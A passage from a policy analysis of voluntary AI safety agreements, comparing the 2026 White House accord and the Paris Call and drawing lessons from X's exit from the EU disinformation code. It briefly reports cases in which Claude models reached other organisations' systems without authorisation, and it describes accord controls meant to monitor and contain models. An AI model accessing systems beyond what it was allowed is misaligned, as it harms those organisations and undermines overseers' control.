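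A serious argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available, one company's safeguards may prevent little additional harm, and users may move to the less careful product. This argument is strongest when the rival's model is as capable and as easy to get. If the rival's product is harder to use or slightly worse at helping someone build a weapon, the first company's safeguards can still prevent harm. Two careless products may also be more dangerous than one, since each gives an attacker another chance of finding a weakness.

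Nobody has good evidence that such a clause has ever restrained a rival. That evidence would be hard to collect, because a company that kept its safeguards for fear of being matched would have no reason to admit it. Based on the wording alone, these clauses are more likely to help several developers weaken their safeguards together. A requirement to give public notice at least allows outsiders to object when this happens.

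### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The two agreements of autumn 2026 could in principle have solved the problem of acting alone. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title is broader than it sounds.

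*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and stop them from hacking or otherwise accessing systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

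| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia and, on Canada's list, Sakana AI |
| Governments | The United States | Nine, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom |
| Main duties of developers | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight | Disclosure of capabilities and risks, shutdown mechanisms, and sharing of information about serious incidents |
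| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Verification | An auditor that each company hires, reporting to a committee of its board | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Penalties | None announced | None |
| Exit terms | None announced | None |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Of the Forum's other members, Google and Meta signed only the accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Amazon appears on neither list. Developers can therefore choose which agreements to sign, much as xAI signed one chapter of the EU code. However, a developer missing from a list has not necessarily refused to sign.

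The Paris Call has more ambitious language. Its signatories commit to strict compliance, overseen by national authorities, with safety standards that those authorities set or recognise. But developers commit to supporting independent evaluation only where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with their existing practices, so a company that already allows no outside testing could argue that it is complying. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

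The accord was nearly as vague at first, with no dates in September, but it later became firmer. At the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By that date, each company also "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

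The accord set deadlines, one of the signs of discipline, without any known exit or threat to leave. A run of security failures is the likelier cause. Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking with incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. One of them, Anthropic, had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems without authorisation.

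The audit could still be superficial. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies are also due to hire them a month before the minimum standards exist, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against. That order makes some sense if the auditors help design the standards, but they would then be checking their own work.

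The accord's auditors report to the company's own directors, and no outside body yet decides whether a company passes, as the Global Network Initiative's board does. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump suggested about ten people might form a committee to oversee the whole enterprise. Such a committee could fill the gap if its members were independent and saw the audits.

For now, President Trump calls the accord "morally binding". Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can punish companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises. The omission doesn't change the law, but it gives little reason to think the administration plans to use it.

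A company that wanted to leave the accord would probably not announce it. It could let 31 December pass without hiring an auditor, or hire one to do very little. The plan for technical controls is the only December promise that companies have to announce, so it will be the easiest to check. An outsider could also ask each company to name its auditor and describe what the auditor may examine. A company's refusal to answer would be better evidence that it had quietly left than anything on the list of signatories.

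Publicly leaving the accord would be riskier than leaving most voluntary bodies, because it would break an agreement with the president of the United States. That risk may hold the group together for a while. But the accord is tied to one administration's priorities, and the same government has recently withdrawn from dozens of international bodies. If the White House lost interest, the companies could stop complying without any of them having to leave.

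### What happened when X left a code backed by law

The clearest exit by a large technology company from a voluntary code was the departure of Twitter, now X, from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. Signatories promised, among other things, to keep searchable records of political advertisements, give researchers access to data, work with fact-checkers and report regularly. Three months earlier, Twitter had filed a report that the Commission criticised as short on data, so the quality of its participation had fallen before it left.

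Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, replied on Twitter that the company's obligations remained, writing "You can run but you can't hide." He was referring to obligations under the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms that August. The act requires them to assess and reduce risks to society, including from disinformation, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

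The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025 for deceptive blue check marks, an inadequate record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The code had also covered advertising records and researchers' access, so leaving it had not freed X from rules on those subjects. But the fine came two and a half years after X left and was not a penalty for leaving. The Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content and misleading information.

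Leaving the voluntary code freed X from regular reports, detailed promises on fact-checking and scrutiny by the other signatories, but X still had to meet the legal minimum. Meta and xAI are in a similar position under the AI Act, except that they never signed the parts they disliked.

Legal backing also changed the behaviour of companies that stayed. The Commission planned to turn the disinformation code into a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act from July 2025, which would subject signatories' commitments to independent audits. Google remained a signatory, but in January 2025 it told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the change took effect. It said that adding fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos was not appropriate or effective for its services.

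The White House accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Companies that accept an outside auditor as a moral obligation may describe the auditor's job much more narrowly once a regulator can read the report. The EU's experience suggests that lawmakers should write down what each company has promised before announcing that the promises will become binding.
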